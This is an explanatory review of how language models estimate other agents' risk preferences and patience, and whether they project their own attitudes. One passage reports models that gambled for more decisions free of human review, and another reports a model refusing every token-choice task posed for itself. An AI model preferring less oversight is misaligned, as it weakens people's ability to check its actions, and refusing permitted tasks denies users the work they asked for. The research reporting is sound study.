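# How language models represent the goals and risk preferences of other agents

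## What it means to model another agent's goals, risk tolerance and time horizon

People increasingly ask language models about third parties, such as what a rival firm will charge, how a foreign government will respond to new sanctions, or what a criminal will try next. A good answer depends on some estimate of what the third party wants, how much risk it accepts and how long it is prepared to wait. Researchers use the term opponent modelling for estimating these things from behaviour or from a description. They disagree about what a language model does when it has little evidence. It may fall back on its own attitudes, assume a textbook rational agent, or still manage to model the particular opponent.

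Suppose an intruder has broken into a company's network and reached a file server. The intruder could copy the server's contents tonight and leave, almost certainly unnoticed, or try for the customer database, which is worth far more but is protected by an alarm. A security analyst at the company describes the situation to a language model and asks which one the intruder will choose. In this example, the intruder is the target agent, meaning the person, state, attacker or program whose choices the model has to predict, explain or act out.

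The analyst can put the problem to the model in at least four ways:

- Predict a choice. Given what we know of this intruder, will it take the file server or try for the database?
- Infer traits from past choices. Given three months of logs, how much risk does this intruder accept?
- Play the agent. The prompt tells the model that it is the intruder and must pick a target. An instruction that describes a character for the model to play or predict is a persona prompt.
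- Choose a reply. Where should the company put its monitoring tonight?

A model that is good at playing an agent, predicting it or responding to it may not be good at the other two. A model trained to be careful might play a burglar as timid but still predict that a burglar would be bold. A model can also respond sensibly to an agent it has misjudged. If a database needs guarding against every plausible intruder, the right defences don't depend on the model's view of this one. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, therefore treated simulating or predicting people's choices separately from inferring people's traits from their choices. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, separated similar tasks in a simulated nuclear crisis. On each turn, a model playing a national leader assessed the situation and the opponent,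 forecast the opponent's next action, and then chose its own public signal and private action. Because the forecast was recorded, readers can check how the model saw its opponent without having to infer it from the model's move.

### Goals, risk and patience as numbers

Decision theorists write an agent's goals as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The function can account for more than money. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) used one with separate weights for an agent's own earnings, its partner's earnings, the gap between the two and the effect on the environment. An intruder's function might have terms for cash, lasting access to the network and embarrassing the victim.

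Where outcomes are uncertain, the standard theory has the agent multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability, add up the results and take the option with the highest total. That total is the option's expected utility. Risk tolerance then comes down to the shape of the function. If each extra unit of prize adds less utility than the one before (a concave curve), the agent will give up some average gain for certainty. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, tried out many families of curve on language models, and one of the commonest in economics is constant relative risk aversion:

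u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r), for r below 1

Here x is the size of the prize and r is the risk-aversion coefficient, which is zero for an agent indifferent to risk, positive for one that avoids it and negative for one that seeks it.

Put the file server at 40, in whatever unit the intruder cares about, and the database at 100. Say the intruder has a 50% chance of getting the database out and otherwise ends up with nothing. With r = 0, utility is just the size of the prize, so the gamble is worth 50 against 40 and the intruder goes for the database. With r = 0.5, utility is twice the square root of the prize. The file server comes to about 12.6 and the gamble to half of 20, which is 10, so this intruder takes the files and leaves. The switch comes where the two options tie:

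40^(1−r) = 0.5 × 100^(1−r), which gives 1−r = ln 0.5 / ln 0.4 ≈ 0.76, so r ≈ 0.24

The certainty equivalent, the sure amount an agent would find as good as the gamble, expresses the same attitude. It is 50 for the intruder with r = 0 and 25 for the one with r = 0.5.

The coefficient r must stay below 1 here because the gamble can end in nothing. At r = 1 or more, the utility of nothing is minus infinity, so the agent would refuse any gamble that might leave it with nothing. The coefficient also depends on where one sets zero. Suppose the intruder with r = 0.5 already holds 100 from an earlier theft and thinks in terms of its total haul. It now compares a sure 140 with an even chance of 200 or 100, and with the same r it gambles.

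The formula also implies that multiplying every prize by the same factor doesn't change an agent's choices, but language models' own choices do not always fit that. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered models gambles with expected values from $10 to $10 million. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% of the expected value for certainty on the smallest gambles and roughly 15% on the largest, so no single r would describe either model across the whole range.

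A separate parameter, the discount factor δ, measures patience. It is the fraction of its present value that a reward keeps when delayed by one period. Suppose the intruder can sell its access today for 60 or stay hidden for twelve months and collect 100. With r = 0, the later reward is worth 100 × δ^12 today, and the two options tie when δ is the twelfth root of 0.6, about 0.958 a month. An intruder with a monthly factor of 0.97 values the later reward at 69 and stays hidden, while one with a factor of 0.95 values it at 54 and sells. Small differences in the monthly factor compound over a year, which makes patience hard to estimate from short-run behaviour.

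"Time horizon" can also mean how far ahead an agent looks. Abels and colleagues modeled this with a separate parameter, the probability that an agent plans only one step ahead on a given decision. An intruder may be willing to wait a year but still sell tonight because it never worked out what waiting would bring.

Risk tolerance and patience are also hard to separate in this simple model, because the same curve governs both. If the waiting intruder has r = 0.5 instead of r = 0, the monthly discount factor at which waiting and selling today are equally attractive rises from 0.958 to about 0.979. An intruder with a monthly factor of 0.97 therefore waits if r = 0 and sells today if r = 0.5, even though the delayed reward carries no risk. An analyst who assumed r = 0 would attribute the early sale to impatience.

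### Why one choice fits many different intruders

Now suppose the logs show that the intruder took the file server and left the database alone. A dislike of risk is one of the four explanations in the table. Any one of them would be enough if the intruder otherwise matched the original example (r = 0, a 50% chance, a prize worth 100, no delay).

| Explanation for taking the safe 40 | What would have to be true |
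|---|---|
| It dislikes risk | r is above about 0.24 |
| It expects detection | It puts its chance of success below 40% |
| It has little use for the prize | The database is worth less than 80 to it |
| It is impatient | The database would take three more months, and its monthly discount factor is below about 0.93 |

These intruders look identical tonight but may behave quite differently next week. If the company replaced the database with another system of the same market value, the intruder with no use for customer records might well target it, while the other three would have no new reason to.

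People who measure preferences know that the same choice can have different explanations. Mikaelson and colleagues note that someone who takes a small certain sum over a chance of a much larger one may prefer certainty, or may have no use for that much money. Abels and colleagues add that in games, choices also depend on the agent's beliefs about other players. A player may cooperate because it cares about its partner, hopes for a favour in return, or has misread the partner.

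Observing more choices helps if they differ in the right ways. In one experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues set a 50% chance of 20 tokens against eleven different sure amounts, from 5 to 15 tokens, and asked about each one fifty times. The amount at which a model switches from the gamble to the sure payment gives its certainty equivalent, and because the prompt states the odds, the model's hidden beliefs about them are less likely to affect its choices. This method still cannot distinguish disliking risk from valuing each additional token less. Abels and colleagues went further and told each model exactly what rule its partner would follow, then varied the stakes, the length of the game and the starting inequality over 500 scenarios per game. A defender cannot control a real intruder's situation this way, and sees only a handful of moves based on the intruder's own estimate of the odds, which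 the defender cannot see.

Agents also make mistakes, or choose for reasons that no tidy utility function captures. Economists allow for this with quantal response, a model of choice in which an agent picks better options more often but not always. Its usual, logit form is:

P(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / Σ exp(β × U(b))

P(a) is the probability of choosing option a, U(a) is that option's expected utility, and the sum in the denominator runs over every available option b. The precision β measures how closely choices follow utility. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. For the intruder with r = 0, the database has an expected utility of 50 and the file server 40. With β = 0.1 the intruder tries for the database 73% of the time, and with β = 0.5 more than 99%. At the lower precision, even an intruder with no dislike of risk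 would take the safe files about one time in four, so a single safe choice is weak evidence of risk aversion. Abels and colleagues stress that the rule describes a pattern of choices and does not require the agent to compute utilities and then choose at random.

Noise in the choice rule can also make risk preferences hard to identify. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) cites an earlier result in economics that a logit rule combined with a constant-risk-aversion utility can fail to identify risk preferences, because the utility gap between two options may shrink towards zero as r grows. In the intruder example, suppose β is 10 and a failed attempt earns a consolation prize of 10, so that the formula also works for r of 1 and above (at exactly 1, economists use the logarithm of x). With these values, an intruder with r = 1 takes the safe 40 about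 91% of the time, one with r = 2 about 57% and one with r = 3 about 51%, so the more cautious intruders appear to choose more randomly. An observed rate of 57% would fit r = 2 and r of about 0.65 equally well. Buchanan and Foster avoid the problem by using a utility function in which the gap keeps moving in one direction as risk aversion rises.

It also helps to check that a fitted curve predicts a model's choices before inferring a personality from it. Wang and colleagues found that their best curve correctly predicted about 94% of new lottery choices by the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only 60% of those by a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each choice was between two options, so 60% is not far above guessing, and I would not give much weight to any risk coefficient estimated for the second model.

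### How people misread each other

Intelligence agencies have worried for decades about mirror-imaging, in which analysts assume that an adversary thinks as they do. The standard warning is in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which Heuer compiled from articles written for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986. An analyst who begins a sentence with "if I were running the Indian Government" is mirror-imaging. The book's example dates from 1977, when American intelligence had evidence of what looked like a South African nuclear test site. Many officials, especially those who knew least about South Africa, tended to dismiss the evidence because they thought the country had no enemy against whom a nuclear weapon would be useful. They were judging the bomb's value to South Africa from an American point of view. Heuer concedes that an analyst with no insight into the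 other side may have to rely on mirror-imaging, but advises against putting much confidence in the result. Davis (2016), in *Simple Culture-Informed Models of the Adversary*, recommends maintaining alternative models of an opponent.

Assuming that the other side is rational is a different error from mirror-imaging, though the two often occur together. On 19 September 1962, American intelligence estimators concluded that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put strategic missiles in Cuba, but photographs taken in October showed them there. Sherman Kent, who ran the office responsible, later defended its work with the words "We could not believe that Khrushchev could make such a mistake." Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, calls this the fallacy of the rational-actor model and points out that Kent himself had warned against mirror-imaging. Smith writes that the estimators imagined the Soviet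 leader as essentially a Russian-speaking Western rational actor, a picture that contains something of both errors.

The estimators were partly right about Soviet goals, since Moscow did fear an American invasion of Cuba, but they misjudged what Khrushchev believed. He thought that once the missiles were operational, the United States would not dare to act. A leader who believed that could rationally send the missiles, so a surprising choice is not always evidence of an unusual attitude to risk.

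Psychologists have measured a related tendency called the false consensus effect, in which people think their own choices are more common than people who chose differently do. In the best-known experiment, Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Forty-eight agreed. Those who agreed guessed on average that 62% of their peers would agree, while those who refused guessed 33%.

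The true figure was 60%, so the students who agreed were nearly right. The evidence for the effect is the gap between the groups, but a gap by itself does not show that anyone reasoned badly, because a student who knows nothing else about the others can reasonably treat their own choice as a small piece of evidence about them. This justification is weaker for a language model predicting an intruder, because the model does not belong to the population it is asked about, although its training text includes a great deal written by people.

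The same students also read more into choices unlike their own. Those who had refused to wear the sandwich board drew stronger conclusions about the personality of someone who wore it than of someone who refused. If an analyst with this habit would have gone for the database, they might conclude that an intruder who did not was very cautious.

The effect has held up in repeated tests. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, reports that a 1985 review of 23 studies, with 115 separate tests, found it to be moderate in size. Its causes are less settled. Some proposed explanations involve protecting one's self-esteem or mixing mainly with similar people, and these do not transfer easily to a language model. Another is that people find their own choice easier to bring to mind than the alternative, which has a more plausible counterpart in a program that produces the continuation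 to which it assigns the highest probability. The human result is a reason to look for the pattern in models, but it is not evidence that models show it.

### Three views of language models

A model's default attitude is the risk tolerance, patience or values it shows in its own choices when nobody has assigned it a role. This is distinct from its implied attitude, which is the risk tolerance or patience that would make its predictions about a target agent correct. For example, if a model uses the analyst's figures for the prizes and the odds and predicts that the intruder will take the file server, the implied r is above 0.24.

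Default attitudes differ between models, and they have changed quickly. On the 20-token gamble, Mikaelson and colleagues found an average certainty equivalent of 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, which works out to an r of about 0.29. For GPT-5.6 it was 9.49, which they count as fully risk-neutral. If each model assumed the intruder shared its own attitude, GPT-4.1 would predict the file server and GPT-5.6 the database. But GPT-5.6 would also predict the database if it assumed a rational intruder, so its answer would not show which of the two errors it had made.

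The risk preferences a model shows also depend on how they are measured. Buchanan and Foster had twelve models answer portfolio questions with a single token and found that all were risk-averse. Abels and colleagues found that preferences measured with standard questionnaire-style tasks did not consistently predict how the same models behaved in strategic games. A default attitude measured on lotteries may therefore be a poor predictor of the attitude a model would show in a story about an intruder.

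On the projection view, a model fills gaps in what it knows about another agent with its own default attitude, so the attitude it attributes to that agent shifts towards its own. On the rational-agent view, a model treats the other agent as maximising expected value, whatever the model itself would choose. On the accurate-picture view, a model forms a separate estimate of each agent from that agent's description and behaviour, and the estimate is accurate enough to predict what that agent will do.

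## The view that models project their own attitudes onto others

A model projects its attitudes onto other agents only if it has attitudes of its own and its predictions about those agents vary with them. There is good evidence that models have their own attitudes, at least toward risk, but less evidence that their predictions about others vary with those attitudes. The most direct study of this second condition used models from early 2024.

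### Attitudes to risk

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each token, it computes a score for every possible one, and a fixed rule turns the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster show that this rule has the same form as quantal response, with scores in place of utilities. If a model has to answer A or B, the gap between the two scores measures how strongly it leans towards one option. Buchanan and Foster read this gap directly from seven models whose weights anyone can download, and estimated it from repeated answers for five commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

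Each question offered two investments, described by their average return (μ) and their standard deviation (σ), which measures how widely returns spread around the average. Buchanan and Foster assumed that a model values an investment at

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where a positive β means that the model dislikes risk. All twelve estimates were positive, from about 0.003 for two Qwen 3 models to 0.011 for Ministral 3. That range is wide enough to change decisions. Compare an investment that returns 10% on average, with a standard deviation of 25%, and one that returns 14% with a standard deviation of 35%. The second comes out ahead for any β below about 0.0057, so on these estimates eight of the models would prefer it, and the other four, GPT-4o among them, would prefer the safer one. If models project, a security team could get a bolder or a more timid intruder just by switching to another model.

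The estimates are sensitive to how the options are presented. When Buchanan and Foster offered the same investment as both A and B, nine of the twelve models put nearly all their probability on one of the two letters. The researchers cancelled this bias by asking every question again with the letters swapped. They also added a third investment that was clearly worse than the other two, which should not have changed the odds between those two. Gemma 4 had the worst average score on this test, equivalent to those odds changing by a factor of about 15. For Llama 3.1 8B, the steadiest model, the equivalent change was about 17%. Models mostly kept the same ranking of the options, but the strength of their preferences changed.

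Buchanan and Foster then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to adopt each of two risk attitudes, one close to risk-neutral (β = 0.0001) and one clearly risk-averse (β = 0.0045). The retrained model's choices closely matched the target in both cases. A developer can therefore set a model's default risk attitude deliberately, and ordinary training may well set one by accident.

All twelve models in that study answered without reasoning first, which probably made them look more cautious than they would in normal use. In the Rethink Priorities benchmark of November 2026, Mikaelson and colleagues found that early OpenAI models moved towards risk neutrality when they could reason before answering or saw all the offers at once. Newer models compute the expected value and act on it almost regardless of the scenario. Scenario details shifted GPT-4o's risk attitude in 10 of the benchmark's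 21 conditions and GPT-5.6's in only one, a decision about a pension fund's investments. When the models chose the option with the higher expected value, GPT-4o did not engage with the scenario in 35% of its replies, compared with 93% for GPT-5.6.

Claude Opus 5 is the main exception among the recent models in the benchmark, with the strongest risk aversion it could project onto others. It gave up more than a fifth of the expected value for certainty in six of thirteen realistic scenarios. In the pension case, it noted that the riskier fund had the higher average return, but chose the safer one because retired teachers could not absorb a shortfall.

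Training seems to explain part of the difference between models. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices, built from three pairs of gambles. They varied the order of the options, whether outcomes appeared as gains or losses, whether the chooser had to explain the decision, and whether it saw stated odds or a list of past results. The models fell into two groups. Among the leading models, the choices of those built for reasoning closely matched those of a calculator of expected payoffs, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. Conversational models stayed below 0.5, and their choices changed with the order of the options, the use of gains or losses, and the request for an explanation. When Ge and colleagues compared open models from the same family, they found that training for mathematical reasoning distinguished the first group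 from the second.

Neither group chose much like the human participants. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched them most closely, with a correlation of 0.42. The researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value, so a broader set would probably show more agreement. Still, a model that projected its own choices onto people in this experiment would often have been wrong, and a conversational model's errors would have depended on which gamble came first.

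A default risk attitude matters more for projection if it holds across situations, because an analyst will ask about networks and ransoms, not lotteries. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tested six models and 100 people on three unrelated tasks: flying a drone through hidden wind, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and investing in a changing market. In each task, participants rated the danger from 0 to 100 and chose how to act. The researchers then fitted a curve relating rated danger to boldness of action. This separates participants who dislike risk from those who merely expect things to go badly, which was not possible from the intruder's single safe choice.

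Five of the six models ranked in the same order of boldness in all three tasks. The headline result of perfect agreement across tasks leaves out the sixth, Grok 4, which was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With all six models included, the order in the drone task agreed only weakly with the order in either of the others (0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). I think this is decent evidence that some models carry an attitude from one domain to another, but the sample is too small to show how many do.

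The same study found that the models' attitudes to risk fell within a narrow part of the human range, which extended from very cautious to very aggressive. If every model projected its own attitudes, the models would all describe an attacker in similar ways. Their predictions might be roughly right for a typical person but badly wrong for a reckless one, who may be the person a security analyst most needs to predict.

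### Patience and values

Researchers have measured patience less often, and the results are less consistent. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. The usual scoring assumes that a reward A delayed by D days is worth A / (1 + kD) today, so a higher k means less patience. Under this formula, unlike the constant discount factor used earlier, a person is most impatient about the near future.

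| Who answered | k | Days until a reward loses half its value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 625 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 |
| People in a comparison group | 0.013 | 77 |
| People dependent on heroin | 0.025 | 40 |

The models look extremely patient. A payment of $100 in a month is worth about $95 today to Claude or Gemini, compared with about $72 to the people in the comparison group. The intruder can sell its access for 60 now or wait a year for 100. If the formula holds over that long a delay, the later payment is worth 63 today with Claude's k, so the intruder waits, but only 17 with the human k, so the intruder sells immediately.

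Other tests suggest that models' choices are much less consistent than these numbers imply. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied both the length of the delay and the extra money offered for waiting. A chooser, whether patient or impatient, should wait more often as the extra money increases and less often as the delay grows. Most of the models did not show that pattern, including several that reason before answering. A questionnaire can still assign such a model a value of k, but that value may be a poor predictor of the model's next choice.

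Choices about money are also hard to interpret, because a model may prefer $100 later to $95 now based on what it knows about bank interest rates, which wouldn't help it predict how long an intruder will stay in a computer network. *EconEvals* (2025) measures patience as an interest rate. It asks a model to choose, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years, and finds the annual rate that best fits the answers. At a continuously compounded rate of 10%, for example, $100 now is worth the same as about $110.50 in a year. A second version of the test states the user's own rate in the prompt and checks whether the model's choices follow it. Using both versions separates the model's default behavior from what it can do once it knows someone else's preferences.

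One scenario in the Rethink Priorities benchmark provides the best recent data on models' default values. Mikaelson and colleagues told each model that it was an AI system choosing between two sets of rules. One let it make a fixed number of decisions in every hundred without human review. The other gave it an equal chance of 80 or 10 such decisions, an average of 45. Claude Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 14 over the gamble, and wrote that it did not value independent decision-making for its own sake. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 chose the gamble over a guaranteed 34, treating independence as a quantity to maximise.

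Suppose an analyst asked these models what a runaway AI agent would do to avoid supervision. If each model projected its own answer onto the agent, Opus 5 would expect it to tolerate tight oversight, and GPT-5.6 would expect it to take risks for more freedom. The models' choices differ sharply, although Mikaelson and colleagues point out that the explanations models give for their choices are not reliable evidence of what caused them.

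### Predictions that follow the model's own answers

The clearest support for the second step in the argument comes from work on the false consensus effect. In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B four stories from the 1977 research by Ross, Greene and House. In one, a professor lets a class vote on whether to write term papers individually or in teams of three. Each model played 40 student characters, half Korean and half American, and estimated how many people would make the same choice as the character.

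The table shows how many percentage points higher the estimated support for an option was when the character had chosen it than when the character had chosen the alternative.

| Story | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 | Mixtral | Students, 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a paper alone or in a team | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 21.5 |
| Sign a supermarket's release form or refuse | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 | 18.3 |
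| Pay a traffic fine or contest it | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 20.1 |
| Vote for or against a space programme | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 17.2 |

Twelve of the models' sixteen gaps were statistically significant. Averaged over the four stories, the gaps ranged from about 7.5 points for Llama 2 to 13.7 for Claude, compared with 19.3 for the students. The models' gaps also varied much more from story to story. Mixtral showed almost no effect in one story and twice the human effect in another.

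Choi and colleagues then tried to weaken the effect. The most effective method was to give the model an argument for the option its character had rejected. In the supermarket story, this reversed Claude's gap, from 25.5 points to 29.5 points in the opposite direction. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the estimate cut GPT-4's gap on the space programme from 20 points to 0.3. But asking GPT-4 to reason and then reconsider raised its gap in the supermarket story from 8.3 points to 24.5, and irrelevant text raised Llama 2's from 1 to 37. The effect seems unlikely to reflect a settled belief that others share one's views, since irrelevant text can increase it so much.

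A bigger problem with reading the result as projection is that the prompts told each character what it had chosen. The researchers did this because most models, when allowed to choose freely, gave the same answer for all 40 characters, which left no opposing group to compare. The experiment therefore shows that a choice stated in the prompt shifts the estimate towards it, but projection, as defined here, requires the model's own default to cause the shift. Choi and colleagues mention in a footnote that free choices produced the effect too, but the characters made differing choices in only four of the sixteen combinations of model and story.

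The paper's tables allow a rough check on whether models project their default choices onto others. Each model preferred one option in each story, except Claude, which split evenly over the traffic fine. That leaves fifteen cases. In twelve of them, when the model's character had made the model's preferred choice, the model also expected most people to make it. The three exceptions were GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral in the traffic story. They contested the ticket every time they were free to choose, but estimated that between 56% and 70% of people would pay, even when their own character had contested it. So these models could hold one preference and attribute another to the public. The other twelve cases are consistent with projection, but the choice written into the prompt accounts for part of the agreement in each.

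Later attempts to repeat the experiment have been largely inconclusive. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reran twelve classic human experiments, including the 1977 false consensus research, on ten newer models. Its main scores measure how often the models reach the same statistical conclusion as people, on a scale from 0 to 1, and average 0.40. The score for individual judgement ranges from 0.11 to 0.67, depending on the model and how the prompt describes the participant. Because this score pools false consensus with three other experiments, it shows that the models imitate people poorly in general but provides little evidence about this effect.

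Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found the opposite of the human result in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. In every condition, the model underestimated how many others shared its preference, by 3.8 to 18.5 points. But the "others" were further runs of the same model. If 95 runs in 100 pick the same option and each guesses that 80 will, the model appears to underestimate agreement by 15 points, even if 80% would be a good guess about people. Bose treats the reversal as an artefact of the method and recommends comparing the estimates with an outside population.

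Another of Bose's experiments is a reason to be cautious about any test built on famous material. In Asch's conformity experiment, a participant matches the lengths of lines after several actors have all given the same wrong answer. gpt-oss-120B never went along with the actors when the prompt gave no hint of what was being tested, but it did so 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment, often after stating the right answer. Choi and colleagues reused the stories from 1977, which models have very likely seen in training, so some of the false consensus they found could be imitation of a known result.

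Two other findings support the second step. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) had one model play every member of a discussion group. The simulated groups reached unanimous answers more often than the human groups they were copying. When the model reasoned before answering, hiding the other members' messages barely reduced the agreement, so most of it came from the same model answering for every member rather than from persuasion. On a reworded version of the puzzle, with no familiar answer to recall, the simulated members mostly agreed on a wrong answer.

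*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* also had two small Qwen models answer the patience questionnaire as a person dependent on heroin. Their discount rate, k, rose by a factor of about 1.6, close to the ratio of roughly 2 between heroin patients and the comparison group. But the models started from their own very patient default, so k reached only 0.0041 in one and 0.0025 in the other. The simulated patients were therefore six to ten times as patient as real ones, and more patient than ordinary people.

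This result is the closest thing to projection in this literature. It comes from role-play rather than prediction, and from two models that were small even by the standards of early 2026. It also doesn't rule out the rational-agent view, because a model that assumed everyone handles money sensibly would also have made the heroin user it played too patient. Payne also reports examples of projection in the simulated nuclear crisis.

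### Why training might produce projection

The same weights produce both a language model's own choices and its predictions about others. The model first learns to predict text by a vast number of writers. Developers then adjust its weights in post-training by rewarding helpful, careful and correct answers. They intend these rewards to change the model's own conduct, but the adjustments could also change its predictions about others.

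If raters reward a model for recommending safe investments, it might learn to recommend them to clients, or it might learn more broadly that the sure option is the better continuation whenever a text presents a choice between a sure thing and a gamble. Both lessons earn the same reward. But the broader one would also apply to a prompt about an intruder choosing between a file server and a guarded database, and the model would portray the intruder as too cautious.

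The evidence that training spreads in this way is indirect. Ge and colleagues found that training models for mathematics changed how they chose between gambles, which was presumably not its purpose. Sun and colleagues suspect that post-training pushes models towards a shared, middling attitude to risk because it averages many people's feedback, though they note that behaviour alone cannot show where the attitudes come from. These studies measured what models choose, so it is still an inference that training also changes what they predict about others.

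Pretraining works against projection to some extent because it rewards models for distinguishing between people. A model that gave gamblers and actuaries the same attitude to risk would be bad at predicting what either group wrote. Post-training may weaken this skill without removing it. If so, projection would appear mostly when the prompt contains little information about the target agent, which is also when an analyst would find it hardest to detect.

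### Whether the default carries over to others

A model can have a default attitude without projecting it onto others, just as a cautious doctor can know that a patient is reckless. If a model does project, the attitude it attributes to others should vary with its own, and one part of the Rethink Priorities benchmark comes close to checking that. Mikaelson and colleagues offered nine models the 20-token gamble in three versions, in which the model chose for itself, for a person, or for another AI system. In the last two, it had to estimate what that person or system would prefer. Five models treated the recipients differently. The table gives the sure amount that each found as good as the gamble, where about 9.5 is risk-neutral and lower figures mean more caution.

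| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

The results for these five models do not fit the view that models simply copy their own attitudes onto others. Kimi K3 is close to neutral for itself but more cautious for a person than any other model. Its r is about 0.06 for itself and about 0.27 for a person, which is just above the 0.24 at which the intruder in the earlier example gives up on the database. Mikaelson and colleagues take the shifts as a sign that models represent people as cautious and other AI systems as neutral or bolder.

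A model's own attitude could still partly influence its estimate of others, which would be a weaker kind of projection. Llama 4 Maverick takes the most risk both for itself and for a person, while Opus 5 takes the least for itself and nearly the least for a person. Across all nine models, the two figures correlate at about 0.44, but nearly all of that correlation comes from Llama and Opus, and nine models are too few to distinguish it from no relationship. The task also mixes prediction with responsibility, since a model might choose cautiously for a person because it thinks one should be careful with other people's winnings, regardless of what it believes they would choose. That reason doesn't apply to an intruder, so the gap between the two figures might shrink or disappear in security work.

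The remaining four models, GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B, were close to neutral for everyone, which fits projection and the rational-agent view equally well. As more models become neutral in their own choices, this kind of comparison will distinguish the two views less often.

In the models whose defaults do differ from neutrality, those defaults are also unstable. A steady trait can influence a model's predictions about others only if it is present when the model makes them. Opus 5's figure on the token gamble changed by up to 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw the eleven offers together or one at a time, and by 0.95 depending on which option came first. It changed by 1.12 when the model chose for a person instead of itself. The layout of the question mattered about as much as whose tokens were at stake. GPT-5.6's figure never changed by more than 0.19.

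This method cannot place Claude Opus 5.5, because the model refused every call in which it had to choose tokens for itself. Its refusals also depended on wording. On the question about human review, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first.

A defender of projection can reply that lotteries are a poor test of whether a model has stable risk attitudes. When a scenario described a serious consequence, such as a bridge closing or regulators seizing a bank, models that departed from expected value did so consistently, and rewording hardly changed their choices. Rewording changed choices much more when the stakes were vague. A burglary that ends in arrest if the alarm goes off also has a serious, explicit consequence, so a model could have a stable default attitude to risk in burglaries even if it has none in lotteries for tokens.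 In that case, a test of projection should measure the model's own choice and its prediction in the same scenario, with the same wording.

Even a strong match between a model's own choices and its predictions of other people's choices would not show which one shapes the other. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which someone asks a model how it made its own choices between money now and money later. The model replied that it had no preferences of its own and that its answer came from "a model of common human decision-making". It said it had recalled that people are impatient, estimated a typical discount rate and worked out where such a person would switch between the two options. If that account is accurate, the model based its own choices on its picture of other people. The account may have been made up afterwards, but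 it describes a process that would make a model's choices and predictions agree without any projection.

*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) argues for a similar view, that models infer preferences from what people do, often wrongly, and then adopt those preferences in their own choices. Its experiments present models with people's currency preferences that contradict the currencies' actual value, and test whether the models adopt them. This is the reverse of projection, because the model takes on other people's preferences instead of attributing its own to them.

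People do not always project either. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) had 73 participants alternate between making choices and predicting someone else's. It estimated each person's values in both roles and found correlations between the two sets of −0.09 to 0.20, none statistically significant. A model that has seen a target agent's past choices may likewise have little need to use its own choices to predict that agent's. Even when predictions do match the predictor's own choices, treating those choices as evidence about others can be sound reasoning.

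The best way for an analyst to fix a bad prediction depends on the direction of influence. When a model overestimates an intruder's caution, its own caution may be the cause. In that case, retraining its attitude, as Buchanan and Foster did with Llama, should make the predicted intruder bolder. If the error instead arises because the model treats both itself and the intruder as a typical person, retraining the model's own choices might not change the prediction, and the analyst would do better to supply facts about this particular intruder.

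## The view that models assume others are rational

On the rational-agent view, a model fills gaps in the description of an intruder by assuming that the intruder maximises expected value, so it can misjudge the intruder without drawing on its own attitudes. In the original example, an intruder who maximises expected value always passes over the file server and tries for the database. A cautious model and a bold one would both predict that choice, and retraining either model's own attitude to risk would not change the prediction.

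Such an error would be unsurprising. Prompts often include the prizes and the odds, so a model that works through the problem can calculate the expected value. If the prompt has no information about how much the intruder dislikes risk, the calculation leaves it out.

### Predicting which gamble people choose

The main evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who compared five models available in early 2024 with human choices in a dataset called choices13k. It contains 13,006 problems in which people picked one of two gambling machines. Typically, one machine might pay a certain $5 and the other might offer an even chance of $10 or nothing. At least 15 people answered each problem, five times each. The researchers used the 9,831 problems that stated the odds and gave people feedback.

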